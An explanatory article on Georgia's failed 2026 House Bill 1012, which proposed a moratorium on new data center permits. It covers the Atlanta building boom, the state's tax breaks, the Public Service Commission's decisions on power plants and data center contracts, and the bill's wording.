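# Georgia's 2026 bill for a statewide moratorium on new data centers

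## Data centers in Georgia up to 2025

House Bill 1012 would have barred Georgia cities and counties from permitting new data centers until March 1, 2027. State representative Ruwa Romman introduced it in January 2026, but it did not become law. Lawmakers in Maryland and Oklahoma filed similar bills at about the same time, and in November 2026 Georgians elected a governor who had campaigned on a pause. The dispute arose from a building boom around Atlanta that accelerated in 2023 and a state tax policy that had encouraged the industry since 2018.

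### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Email, online banking, streaming video and AI chatbots all run on these servers. The servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes that heat also needs electricity. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors, puts electricity at about three-fourths of a typical data center's operating expenses. Developers therefore plan and price data centers by the megawatt, whereas they would use square feet for an office building. A finished data center almost always employs fewer than 100 people, and often fewer than 50.

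AI made new data centers much larger. A rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, draws around 10 kilowatts in a general-purpose data center and around 60 in one built for AI, because the AI rack is full of processors that do many calculations at once. A hall with 1,000 AI racks therefore draws about 60 megawatts instead of 10, not counting cooling. Companies also want these processors close together, because training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

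Data center projects in the Atlanta area have grown from single buildings to large campuses. The city's best-connected data center is a ten-story, century-old building at 56 Marietta Street downtown. In Fayette County, south of the city, the developer QTS planned 16 buildings with 7 million square feet of floor space, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta was primed for the data center boom* (2025). Project Sail, a $17 billion proposal in Coweta County, would cover 831 acres and need an estimated 900 megawatts.

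The average Georgia home used 1,074 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month in 2024, according to *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table from the federal Energy Information Administration. One megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) running nonstop comes to about 730,000 kilowatt-hours a month, or the use of about 680 homes. At that rate, Project Sail's 900 megawatts would use as much electricity as roughly 612,000 homes, or about one in eight of the state's residential customers.

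That is an upper bound, since servers do not always run at full load. The comparison is also better suited to a month's energy use than to a hot afternoon, when air conditioners raise household demand far above average but a data center's demand changes little.

### Why the industry chose Georgia

Developers choose sites largely by elimination. According to Justice and Shepherd, companies first rule out regions prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes. They prefer places that already have roads, water lines and fast fiber-optic connections, and they care most about the cost and availability of electricity. They usually consider tax breaks last, once they have a short list.

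Georgia did well on most of this before AI came along. Atlanta began as the end point of a rail line, and telecommunications companies later found it easy to run fiber along the tracks and highways that met there. The 1996 Olympics brought more cable because foreign broadcasters needed it. Much of this cable comes together at 56 Marietta, a "carrier hotel", or building where many networks connect to one another. A 450-mile line also links Atlanta to a station in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, where undersea cables come ashore.

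Industrial power was cheap in Georgia, averaging 7.21 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to EIA's *Electric Power Annual* (2025). At that price, a 100-megawatt data center running nonstop would spend about $63 million a year on electricity, compared with about $189 million at California's average of 21.53 cents. But industrial power was even cheaper in Arkansas, at 6.61 cents, and no hub on Atlanta's scale grew up there, so low prices can't fully explain Atlanta's growth as a data center hub.

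Google's *Douglas County, Georgia* gives developable land as a reason the company built west of Atlanta, along with energy infrastructure and an available workforce. Google has had a data center presence in the region since 2003, fifteen years before Georgia created a tax exemption for the industry.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies rushed to secure computing space. Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, was running short of power and land, and Atlanta was the obvious next choice in the Southeast. Mike Lash of the real estate services firm CBRE compared the national market to a pyramid of Champagne glasses, in which the top glass fills first and then spills into the second tier.

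### The 2018 tax exemption and the 2024 veto

The Georgia General Assembly's *HB 696* (2018) exempted qualifying data centers and their customers from sales tax on computer equipment and much of the equipment that supports it, including backup generators, cooling towers, batteries and cabling. To qualify, a company had to create 20 jobs and spend a minimum amount within seven years: $250 million in a county of more than 50,000 people, $150 million in a county of 30,000 to 50,000, and $100 million in a smaller one. A company that fell short had to repay the tax with interest. The Georgia Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, presented the tiers in *Data Center Legislation* as a way to bring the industry to rural communities.

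The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1291* (2022) made the terms more generous. It moved the end date from December 31, 2028 to December 31, 2031, and cut the requirement in the smallest counties to $25 million and five jobs. In the largest counties, however, the minimum stayed at $250 million and the number of jobs required rose to 25. The aim of attracting data centers to rural areas has had limited success so far, as most of the state's existing and planned data centers are still in greater Atlanta.

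It is uncertain how much of the boom the exemption caused, and the official estimate fell from 90% to 30%. A 2022 study by the same university institute attributed 90% of data center construction in the state to the exemption. That figure was an assumption based on Virginia, because too few companies had used Georgia's exemption to provide data. Justice and Shepherd used records on 34 Georgia data centers and a database of facilities in all 50 states to build a statistical model that accounted for competing tax breaks in neighboring states. They estimated that the exemption caused 30% of the construction and that the other 70% would have happened anyway. This estimate is much better founded than the earlier one and fits what they report about how companies choose sites. However, they warn that repealing a tax break can make companies nervous about investing in a state for the long term. The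 revenue that Georgia gave up also became a subject of dispute in 2026.

By early 2024 Republican legislative leaders were arguing that data centers strained the electric grid, as Williams reported in *Kemp vetoes bill suspending data centers tax break*. Four Republicans sponsored the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1192* (2024), which would have stopped the state from issuing new tax exemption certificates between July 1, 2024 and June 30, 2026. A 14-member commission would have studied the grid in the meantime and recommended where data centers should go. Companies could still have built data centers during those two years, but those without a certificate would have had to pay the tax.

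The House passed the bill 96 to 71 on February 27 and the Senate 29 to 22 on March 14, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *GA HB1192*. Twenty-nine votes is the minimum for passing a bill in the Georgia Senate. The industry lobbied hard against the bill, and the Georgia Chamber of Commerce urged Governor Brian Kemp, also a Republican, to veto it.

Kemp vetoed the bill on May 7, 2024. In *Veto Messages*, Kemp (2024) objected that the legislature had extended the exemption only two years earlier and that the "abrupt July 1, 2024 deadline" would undermine investments companies had made in reliance on the exemption. The bill's text partly supports this objection. Its only exception was for customers who had already signed a contract with a data center that had already applied for a certificate. A developer who had bought land and ordered equipment but not yet applied would not have qualified.

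After the veto, Greg LeRoy, director of Good Jobs First, a group skeptical of business incentives, told the Associated Press that every carve-out in a tax code creates a lobby to defend it. ABC News ran the story as *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*. The suspension bill was the only one to advance from a monthslong legislative review of all of Georgia's tax breaks for industry.

### Growth around Atlanta

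CBRE publishes data center capacity figures for the largest American markets twice a year. The figures below come from Metro Atlanta CEO's *Atlanta's Data Center Pipeline Hits Record High* (2024), which reported CBRE's earlier numbers, and from two CBRE releases, *Atlanta Emerges as National Leader in Data Center Net Absorption* (2025) and *Atlanta Emerges as One of North America's Fastest Growing Data Center Hubs* (2026). Net absorption is the space tenants newly leased in a year minus the space they gave up. The first figure for operating capacity is calculated from the 222% growth CBRE reported for 2024.

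| Metro Atlanta, in megawatts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating capacity at year's end | about 310 | 1,000.4 | 1,459.2 |
| Under construction at year's end | 732.6 | 2,159.3 | 2,076 |
| Net absorption during the year | 18 | 705.8 | 456 |

Operating capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. In 2024 Atlanta became the first major market to pass Northern Virginia in net absorption since CBRE began tracking it, and by the end of 2025 it was the second-largest market in the country, with only 2% of its space vacant. Data centers operating or under construction totaled about 3,500 megawatts. For comparison, the state's power plants had a combined capacity of 39,746 megawatts in 2024, according to EIA's *Georgia Electricity Profile 2024* (2025).

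The table also shows the pace easing in 2025, with slightly less under construction at the end of the year than at the start. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's data center rush hits new peak* (2026) gave 3,968 megawatts under construction in 2025, up 15% from 2024. That number seems to be the sum of CBRE's midyear and year-end counts, since the newspaper's figure for 2024, 3,450 megawatts, matches the sum of that year's two counts. Adding the counts includes a project twice if it was under construction at both times, so the year-end figures are the safer guide. Lash attributed the slowdown to physical limits on building, such as the supply of power, and said that demand had not weakened.

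Justice and Shepherd counted 63 active data centers in Georgia in December 2025, 35 under construction and 249 announced. The research firm Baxtel counted at least 163 in metro Atlanta alone, according to Georgia Trend's *Data Center Dominance*; the two counts presumably differ on what counts as a single data center. The number of announced projects is an especially uncertain guide to how many will be built, because developers commonly scout sites in several states for a single project. Local governments still had to deal with the proposals, whether or not they were built. Developers filed six applications for the state's review of large projects in the 11 counties around Atlanta from 2020 to 2022, and 44 from 2023 to May 2025.

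### Who must approve a data center

A data center developer in Georgia needs separate permissions from several bodies, and no single official or agency approves the whole project. Some of the steps overlap in time.

1. A large project normally begins with a Development of Regional Impact review, in which planners look at what it would do to roads, water supply and other infrastructure, including in neighboring communities. The result is advice. The city or county still makes the decision.

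2. If the zoning of the land does not allow a data center, the developer has to ask the elected city council or county commission to rezone it. Rezoning changes what an owner may use a piece of land for. It requires a public hearing, and residents have their best chance of stopping a project here, because elected members have wide discretion to say no. Local governments can also write limits into their zoning codes in advance: Atlanta bars data centers near its transit stations, along the Beltline trail and in certain neighborhoods.

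3. The city or county then issues permits, each of which allows a specific piece of work, such as clearing the land or putting up a building. Local staff check the plans against existing rules and have much less room to refuse than a council does. A developer whose land already has the right zoning can go straight to this step, so a freeze on permits catches projects that a freeze on rezoning would miss.

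4. The state's Environmental Protection Division handles environmental permits. Data centers keep large banks of generators for power failures, and these can require an air quality permit. A site that takes large amounts of water from a river or well, and not from a city system, may need a state permit for that as well.

5. Finally, a utility has to agree to supply the power. For much of the state this is Georgia Power, an investor-owned company that answers to the Public Service Commission (PSC), a body of five elected members. The PSC does not rule on individual data centers. It decides which power plants Georgia Power may build, what rates the company may charge and what terms it may set for very large customers. New customers of this size may also shop around, and some buy from a cooperative or a city utility whose rates the PSC does not set.

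Local governments have the most direct power over data center projects, and they also stand to gain property tax from them, often a great deal even after local tax breaks. The head of Fayette County's development authority predicted that the QTS campus would bring in more than $40 million a year within a decade and become the county's largest taxpayer. But data centers also require new power plants and transmission lines, which are a cost for the whole electric system, and county commissions have no say over who pays for them. The PSC addressed that question in a series of decisions in 2025. Meanwhile, a number of cities and counties adopted their own temporary bans while they rewrote their zoning codes.

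### How a Georgia bill becomes law

The Georgia General Assembly has a 180-seat House and a 56-seat Senate. It convenes on the second Monday of January for 40 legislative days. Recesses do not count toward the 40, so the session lasts until late March or early April. In 2026 the last day was April 2, according to the assembly's official calendar.

State attorneys draft a bill at a legislator's request, and the legislator files it with the clerk of the House or the secretary of the Senate. Since 2024, legislators have not been able to file bills before the session begins, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Legislative Process*. The constitution requires three readings on separate days. At the first, a clerk reads the title aloud and the presiding officer sends the bill to a committee. In the House, the second reading follows on the next legislative day and is a formality, since the committee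 already has the bill.

Most bills die in committee, usually without a vote. The committee can hold a bill and issue no report. *The Life of a Law*, the state's guide, explains that members can force a bill out after ten legislative days if two-thirds of the chamber sign on. Even a favorable committee report does not guarantee a vote by the full chamber, because a separate Rules Committee chooses which bills come up each day. In 2025, a Senate bill on data centers' energy costs cleared one committee and then stalled in Rules, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *As data centers flock to Georgia, state lawmakers haven't pumped the brakes* (2025).

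A bill that reaches the floor gets its third reading, followed by debate and a vote. To pass, it needs yes votes from a majority of all the seats in the chamber (91 votes in the House or 29 in the Senate), so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

A bill must also pass the chamber where it started by the end of the 28th legislative day, known as Crossover Day, or it is dead. The Current's *Legislature 101* (2025) mentions "a few loopholes"; legislators sometimes attach the text of a dead bill to one that is still moving. House Bill 1192 passed the House in 2024 with two days to spare. In 2026 Crossover Day fell on March 6, less than eight weeks after the session opened, and the House worked until 1 a.m. the next day, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Follow Crossover Day action live from the Georgia Capitol* (2026).

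The bill goes through committee and a floor vote again in the second chamber. Both chambers must approve identical text. If they cannot agree, three members from each can meet as a conference committee and propose a compromise.

The governor then has six days to sign or veto a bill that arrives during the session. Most bills arrive later, and the governor has 40 days after adjournment to act on those. A bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 120 votes in the House and 38 in the Senate. House Bill 1192 had passed with 96 votes in the House and 29 in the Senate.

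The legislature works in two-year terms. A bill that fails to pass in the first year carries over to the second, but it expires if it hasn't passed by the end of that year, and a sponsor who wants to try again must file a new bill. Because 2026 was the second year of a term, House Bill 1012, which Romman filed that January, had only one session in which to pass.

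## Electricity and who pays for it: the decisions of 2025

When Romman filed House Bill 1012 in January 2026, the PSC had just spent a year deciding how Georgia Power could serve data centers and who would pay for the power plants they needed. Its five members, all Republicans, approved contract terms for very large customers in January 2025, a three-year freeze on base rates in July and nearly 10 gigawatts of new capacity in December. Two of the five had lost their seats before the December vote.

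### How a regulated utility makes money

Georgia Power's household customers cannot switch to a competitor, so the PSC sets rates meant to cover the company's reasonable costs plus a profit. The company earns that profit on investments such as power plants, and not on fuel such as gas, which customers repay at cost. When it builds a plant, the cost enters its "rate base", the investment on which the PSC allows a return, and shareholders earn that return until customers have paid the plant off.

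A hypothetical utility builds a $1 billion plant that will last 40 years. It borrows half the money at 5% interest and gets the other half from shareholders, who may earn 10%. In the first year, customers pay $25 million toward the plant itself, $25 million in interest and $50 million in profit, or $100 million before taxes, fuel and upkeep. Interest and profit shrink each year as customers pay down the balance. Over 40 years, customers pay about $2.5 billion for the plant, including about $1 billion in profit.

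Georgia Power's actual figures have a similar ratio. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025) estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the operating life of the $20 billion in plants and batteries the company wanted to build. Newsome is the PSC's director of utility finance, and the other two are consultants. They testified for the agency's advocacy staff, who argue for the public interest in cases before the commissioners.

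Critics say this system rewards a utility for building, because a utility that buys power from someone else's plant, or helps customers use less, adds little or nothing to its rate base. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two economists who described it in 1962. Georgia slightly offsets the incentive to build by letting Georgia Power collect an "additional sum" on power it buys, which the PSC set at $2.65 per kilowatt a year in December 2025. That is about $7.5 million a year for the 2,821 megawatts of purchases in that month's package. The projects the company would own were to cost $16.3 billion to build, which presumably excludes some of the financing costs and property taxes in the staff's $20 billion figure. On the terms of the example above, those projects would earn shareholders about $800 million in the first year.

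The utility's incentive to build doesn't prove that any particular plant is unnecessary. The Public Service Commission must certify the need for a plant before construction starts, and it can refuse to let the company charge customers for money it spent badly. But a high demand forecast justifies more building, so someone who doesn't profit from building should check the utility's forecast.

### The rule for large-load customers

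In 2022, Georgia Power expected to need 400 more megawatts over seven years. Its forecast rose to 6,600 megawatts in 2023 and 8,500 in 2025, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). Building on this scale exposed other customers to a new risk that a data center company would ask for power, wait while the utility built plants to supply it, and then leave or never open.

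On January 23, 2025, the PSC unanimously approved a rule, requested by Georgia Power, for new customers that need 100 megawatts or more. The rule lets the company lengthen contracts from 5 years to 15 and require a minimum bill. It also lets the company charge data centers for the power plants and lines that supply them, as well as for equipment at the site (Georgia Public Service Commission, *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers*, 2025). It set no prices. Instead, the commissioners ordered Georgia Power to use its discretion "in a manner designed to protect existing customers" (Georgia Public Service Commission, *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company's Rules and Regulations*).

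The Georgia Public Service Commission set out the details in April, in its *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations*. Each month, a large-load customer pays the regular rate for the power it used or its minimum bill, whichever is higher. A customer that ends its contract early owes the minimum bill for every remaining month. For example, if the minimum were $10 million a month, a data center that closed five years into a 15-year contract would owe $1.2 billion. The contracts also require collateral, because a company that closes a data center may be short of money.

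The protection therefore depends on how high the minimum is, which the staff could not check in advance because Georgia Power had given them a framework but no calculation they could reproduce. They found the framework reasonable in concept and kept the right to object to each contract. A contract goes through unless the staff object within 30 days and the commissioners then act within another 30 days. The PSC can later raise the regular rates a data center pays, but it cannot change the minimum bill in a signed contract.

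### The freeze on base rates

Base rates pay for plants, lines and running costs, but not fuel. On July 1, 2025, the commissioners voted unanimously to leave them unchanged through the end of 2028. Georgia Power customers' monthly bills had risen by an average of $43 since 2022, according to *Georgia PSC Vote Keeps Public in the Dark About Energy Rates*, a statement from the NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the deal.

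The freeze replaced a rate case that Georgia Power was due to file that day. The company had forecast that its revenue would fall $2.588 billion short over the three years, and the staff feared that a contested case would end in higher rates. According to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Granting Joint Petition of Georgia Power Company* (2025), accounting changes covered $853 million of the gap. Some only spread old costs over more years. For example, customers would take 13 years to finish paying for certain retired plants. The company may still earn between 9.5% and 11.9% on shareholders' money during the freeze and must share 80% of anything above that range with customers.

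Opponents warned that the costs of serving data centers could accumulate and be passed on to customers later (Associated Press, *Regulators approve plan for Georgia Power to freeze base rates through 2028*, 2025). PSC staff saw an advantage in waiting because the commission would have real data on large-load customers by 2028. Georgia Power must file its next rate case by July 1, 2028, and show how it would divide the costs of the new capacity and the revenue from data centers among groups of customers.

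The freeze did not cover fuel and storm costs. NRDC predicted that customers would pay more once the PSC dealt with the costs of Hurricane Helene and other storms. But in May 2026 the commissioners decided the fuel and storm cases together, and a typical bill fell by $4.03 a month, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Bigger Savings for Ratepayers* (2026).

### The November 2025 election

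Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, defeated Republican commissioners Tim Echols and Fitz Johnson in November 2025, each with more than 60% of the statewide vote. Their campaigns focused on six recent rate increases that the PSC had allowed Georgia Power, according to the Associated Press' *Georgia Regulators Approve Huge Electric Generation Increase for Data Centers* (2025). The result is better evidence of anger about bills than of opposition to data centers, though by then many voters connected the two.

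Johnson and Hubbard took office on January 1, 2026, which left Republicans with a 3–2 majority. Romman cited the timing of PSC elections as a reason for a pause. In November 2026, Democrats won a majority that takes effect in January 2027, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator* (2026).

### The approval of 10 gigawatts

Georgia Power applied in July 2025 for 26 new power sources totaling 9,886 megawatts, on top of the roughly 22,000 megawatts it already had. The company said 80% of the new capacity would serve data centers. NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers* put the share at 90%.

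The advocacy staff at first opposed most of the request. Newsome and colleagues counted only the large-load customers that had signed contracts by early October, added a margin of spare capacity, and concluded that Georgia Power needed 3,125 megawatts. They recommended another 4,298 megawatts only if more data centers signed contracts, and advised the PSC to reject the rest. The table totals their recommendations by type of source.

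| Megawatts | Staff: approve | Staff: approve if more data centers sign | Staff: reject | PSC: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 2,125 | 2,935 | 757 | 5,817 |
| Batteries | 1,000 | 1,013 | 1,656 | 3,669 |
| Solar with batteries | 0 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Purchase from Mississippi Power | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 3,125 | 4,298 | 2,463 | 9,886 |

Gas made up 59% of the approved capacity and batteries 37%. Batteries only store electricity, so other plants have to charge them. Of the gas capacity, 3,692 megawatts would come from new units at Georgia Power's Bowen, Wansley and McIntosh sites, and the other 2,125 from existing plants whose output the company would buy.

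The staff did not recommend any of the new gas units unconditionally. They preferred the existing plants partly because these carried no risk of construction delays or cost overruns. Georgia Power would own 32% of the capacity the staff wanted to approve outright, compared with 71% of the full request. Critics of utility incentives would expect this difference, though batteries and new gas units also have benefits that capacity figures don't measure.

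The staff also estimated that the full request would add $3.4 billion a year to what Georgia Power needed to collect from customers, or about $20 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Another staff panel warned that without signed contracts there was "no guarantee those costs will not be passed on to existing customers", according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2025).

In December the staff and Georgia Power reached a settlement. The staff accepted all 9,886 megawatts, and in return the company made a pledge about household bills from 2029 through 2031. The company also agreed that if a project runs over budget, it will not ask for more money until six months before the project is due to open. The staff dropped their proposal to cap what Georgia Power could recover at the company's own cost estimates.

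Environmental groups had asked the PSC to delay its decision until January 20, after Johnson and Hubbard would have taken their seats, but Chairman Jason Shaw refused. The commissioners approved the settlement 5–0 on December 19, 2025. According to the PSC's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*, they rejected every change outside groups proposed, including a plan from the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy to deny the new gas units and approve only as much battery and solar capacity as signed contracts required.

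### What Georgia Power promised

Georgia Power pledged that revenue from large-load customers would put at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's rates in 2029, 2030 and 2031. That would require at least $556 million a year in revenue from those customers, according to *Stipulated agreement reached to help keep electricity affordable* (2025) by Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent.

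The PSC will apply the pledge in the rate case due in 2028, when it sets rates for the following three years. It will assume that data centers bring in at least a certain amount of revenue, and Georgia Power must absorb any shortfall. Shaw and the company cite this "backstop" as protection for ratepayers. The table of minimum revenue is blank in the public version of the PSC's *Stipulation*, so outsiders cannot check how the company calculated the $8.50 from revenue.

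Georgia Power could keep its pledge of downward pressure on bills even if bills rise. A typical household paid a little over $175 a month in late 2025, including taxes. If other costs would have raised that to $195, the pledge would bring it to $186.50, still more than the household paid before. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Lame duck commission sides with Georgia Power and data centers* adds that the company's model charges new large-load customers only part of the new plants' cost. The rest could raise household bills.

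### Do data centers raise other customers' bills?

They can do either. A power system has fixed costs, mainly for plants and lines, that stay about the same however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has $6 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 60 million megawatt-hours. Fixed costs then come to $100 for each megawatt-hour, roughly the amount a household uses in a month.

Now the utility builds plants for data centers at an extra cost of $3 billion a year. If the data centers buy 40 million megawatt-hours, the utility can spread $9 billion over 100 million megawatt-hours, and the household's share falls to $90. If they buy only half that much, the share rises to $112.50. The household pays the same as before if the data centers buy 30 million megawatt-hours, three-quarters of the forecast. Spare capacity at existing plants would lower the household's share, since the utility could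 sell more power without building as much.

Georgia Power's chief executive, Kim Greene, relies on the favorable case in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* (2026), crediting the state's long-term planning and the PSC's protections. Minimum bills make the unfavorable case less likely, because a data center that uses less power than expected still has to pay. But they apply only to customers that have signed contracts, and only until those contracts end. Newsome and colleagues list an operating life of 45 years for the new gas units. A 15-year contract would end with 30 years left, and the backstop covers only three years. Hubbard compared the plan to taking out a mortgage to build an addition for a roommate, who might move out and leave the homeowner with the payments.

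Newsome and colleagues calculated the staff's $20 figure by dividing $3.4 billion by the 165.7 million megawatt-hours Georgia Power expected to need in 2031. That total averages about 18,900 megawatts around the clock, more than the company's highest demand in the winter of 2024–25 (16,236 megawatts), so it must include most of the expected growth. The figure is therefore not quite the cost to households if data centers don't come, although it is often quoted that way. If a third of the expected sales never appeared and the costs stayed the same, it would be about $31 a month.

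Costs would probably change, however. The PSC's staff say that if demand falls short, Georgia Power must drop some power purchases, close its least efficient plants and look for other customers. The commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) also says there is ample time to alter or reverse the approvals if contracts do not materialize. Changing them becomes harder as construction advances. The $20 also excludes what data centers would contribute to the cost of the existing system, so subtracting Georgia Power's $8.50 from it does not give a household's net cost.

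The main uncertainty is how much power data centers will use. The staff found in 2025 that large-load customers were arriving more slowly than Georgia Power had forecast. National projections vary widely too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and in June 2026 it projected a share of 9.5% to 15.3% for 2030, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Powering Data Centers While Protecting Georgia Ratepayers* (2026).

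Demand looked firmer by August 2026, when Georgia Power won approval for its seventh contract under the 2025 rule. The contract covers an OpenAI campus that could draw 3,200 megawatts, about 40% of the new capacity the utility had set aside for data centers. This made idle plants in the early 2030s less likely, but it also made the system more dependent on one customer in one industry. It is too early to tell whether data centers will lower other customers' bills, because base rates will not change until 2029. The case that they will is reasonably strong for the three years after that, provided the data centers' minimum bills are high enough. It is much weaker for the 2040s, when Georgians will still be paying for the gas plants and the first contracts will have run out.

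### Safeguards added in 2026

The staff had a chance to ask for more in the OpenAI contract. OpenAI planned to spend $20 billion on the campus, in Effingham County near Savannah. At full demand, the campus would use roughly the output of three reactors at Plant Vogtle, Georgia Power's largest nuclear plant. Kann and Swartz (2026) reported in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that the staff and the company announced their agreement about an hour before the deadline for an objection.

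Georgia Power raised its pledge from $8.50 to $15 a month for 2029 through 2031. It now expected large-load contracts to bring in $950 million a year in extra revenue, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. OpenAI agreed to let Georgia Power cut its supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand on the grid is highest. This may help other customers more than the larger pledge does, because utilities build enough plants to meet the year's highest demand, and they need fewer plants if a customer can use less at those times.

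The company also promised not to try to recover lost revenue from "residential and small business customers" if a large-load customer ends its contract early, according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power’s massive contract with OpenAI* (2026). The promise does not protect factories and other large businesses, nor does it apply if a data center leaves after its full 15 years. Georgia Power must tell the PSC within 15 days when a large-load customer cancels, and it will publish a summary of each new contract.

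Outsiders may not be able to judge a minimum bill from a summary. Fortune reported that the public copy of the OpenAI contract was entirely blacked out. NRDC (2026) had urged the staff to hold Georgia Power to what Southern had told investors, that minimum bills would recover all the costs new customers bring to the system. Liz Coyle, director of the consumer group Georgia Watch, saw some benefits in the agreement but said it was "full of 'ifs'" that could still let costs shift to other ratepayers.

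By October 2026, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter was asking for a separate rate class for data centers, which it argues would make it easier to compare what they pay with what they cost (Sierra Club, 2026). It also wants penalties for breaking agreements, and a statewide moratorium until these and other protections are in place. Data centers and manufacturers drove profits in the third quarter of 2026 at Southern, which owns Georgia Power, according to Swartz (2026), in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*.

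## What House Bill 1012 would have done

The Georgia General Assembly's 32-line *House Bill 1012* would have added Section 36-80-32 to the part of the Georgia Code on local government. The section would have barred local permits for data centers until March 1, 2027, but exempted any permit a city or county issued before July 1, 2026. A separate bill, House Bill 1059, would have combined a ban of two and a half years with a study. Both bills stopped at second reading, according to BillTrack50 (2026) and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026), so no court had to interpret their wording, which is unclear in several places.

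### Purpose and definition

The General Assembly would have declared in subsection (a) that data centers are "a valuable economic resource" but that the public interest required a pause in new construction. The pause was meant to allow a full understanding of data centers' impact on the state's "natural resources, environment, and vital areas". Romman told The Atlanta Voice that the goal was to give local and state officials time to adopt regulations.

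The purpose clause does not mention electricity bills or power plants, which had occupied the PSC for all of 2025. This is probably because the constitutional provision behind the bill lets the legislature restrict land use to protect the environment but does not address utility rates.

Subsection (b) defines a data center as a facility, campus or group of connected facilities that "houses working servers" and is developed to "cool, secure, and connect data". The definition sets no minimum size, so the ban would have covered a one-megawatt computing center for a college as well as the 900-megawatt Project Sail.

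It is unclear whether the bill would have covered a new hospital with a server room, because its definition has no word such as "primarily" to exclude buildings that house working servers but are built mainly for another purpose. A North Carolina bill from the same year avoided this problem by covering only facilities designed for a load of 100 megawatts or more whose primary purpose was to store, manage and process data (UNC School of Government, 2026). One advantage of Georgia's broad definition is that a developer could not have escaped the ban by splitting a campus into smaller projects.

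The bill's title refers to "new data centers", but the ban covers permits for the "construction or development of a data center". The ban would seem to apply to another building on an existing campus, since the definition of a data center includes campuses. It probably would not apply to a permit to replace a chiller in a working data center, though the text has no exception for repairs.

### The ban on local permits

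Subsection (c) would have barred all counties, cities, local authorities and other political subdivisions of the state from issuing permits, licenses or certificates to build a data center. The ban would have covered only approvals issued under powers granted by four titles of the Georgia Code.

| Title | Subject | Example of what the ban would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Local government | Special use permits |
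| 8 | Buildings and housing | Building permits |
| 12 | Conservation and natural resources | Permits to clear and grade land |
| 25 | Fire protection and safety | Fire officials' approvals, where they take the form of a permit or certificate |

Many cities and counties issue their own permits to clear and grade land. Elsewhere, the state's general permit applies and the Environmental Protection Division enforces it, according to *Planning, Zoning, and Land Use in Georgia* (2022), a handbook from ACCG, the association of Georgia's county governments. House Bill 1012 did not bind state agencies, so where the state permit applies, a developer could apparently have prepared a site during the ban but could not have obtained a local building permit for it.

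The ban would also have applied in the 37 of Georgia's 159 counties that had no zoning ordinance as of 2022, where developers never needed to have land rezoned.

The bill does not mention rezoning. When a county rezones land, its commissioners vote to amend an ordinance, and an amendment is not a permit, license or certificate in the ordinary sense. The most natural reading is that local governments could have kept rezoning land for data centers throughout the ban, and that developers could have had sites ready for March 2027. The ban covered only the documents it listed, though an opponent of a project might have argued that rezoning is a step toward "development".

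A local government issues a special use permit when its zoning code allows a use in a district only after case-by-case approval. State law treats this as a zoning decision, with the same kind of public hearing as a rezoning, but the result is still a permit. The ban would therefore probably have stopped a county from approving data centers by special use permit, while a neighboring county that used rezoning could have kept approving them.

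Subsection (c) restricted governments and placed no duty on builders, so the ban was narrower than the prohibition on construction described in the bill's title. A company that already had all its permits could have kept building, so most of the roughly 2,000 megawatts under construction around Atlanta at the end of 2025 would presumably have gone ahead. The ban also seems not to cover certificates of occupancy, which let owners start using finished buildings, because construction is over by then.

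### Eight months

The ban would have started as soon as the governor signed the bill or let it become law without a signature. But subsection (d) exempted all permits issued before July 1, 2026, so the ban would have had no practical effect until then. It would have applied from that date through February 28, 2027, a period of 243 days, or eight months.

The governor had until May 12 to act on bills that arrived at the end of the 2026 session. If House Bill 1012 had become law on that date, developers would have had 50 days to obtain permits and would have known the exact deadline. They would probably have rushed to apply in May and June.

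The overlap may be a drafting accident. House Bill 1059 has almost the same definition, ban and exemption, and the two bills have nearly consecutive drafting numbers. The ban in House Bill 1059 begins on July 1, 2026, so an exemption for earlier permits makes sense there. Whoever drafted House Bill 1012 may have kept the July date and changed only the law's effective date. The sponsors may instead have wanted a grace period. Kemp had objected to the "abrupt" deadline in the 2024 tax bill, and this deadline gave developers at least some warning.

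The exemption protected individual permits, not entire projects. If a developer had received a grading permit on June 15 and applied for a building permit on July 10, crews could have graded the site all autumn, but the county could not have let them start on the building until March. A company planning a campus of 16 buildings, as QTS did in Fayette County, could have finished the buildings that had permits but would have had to wait to build the rest.

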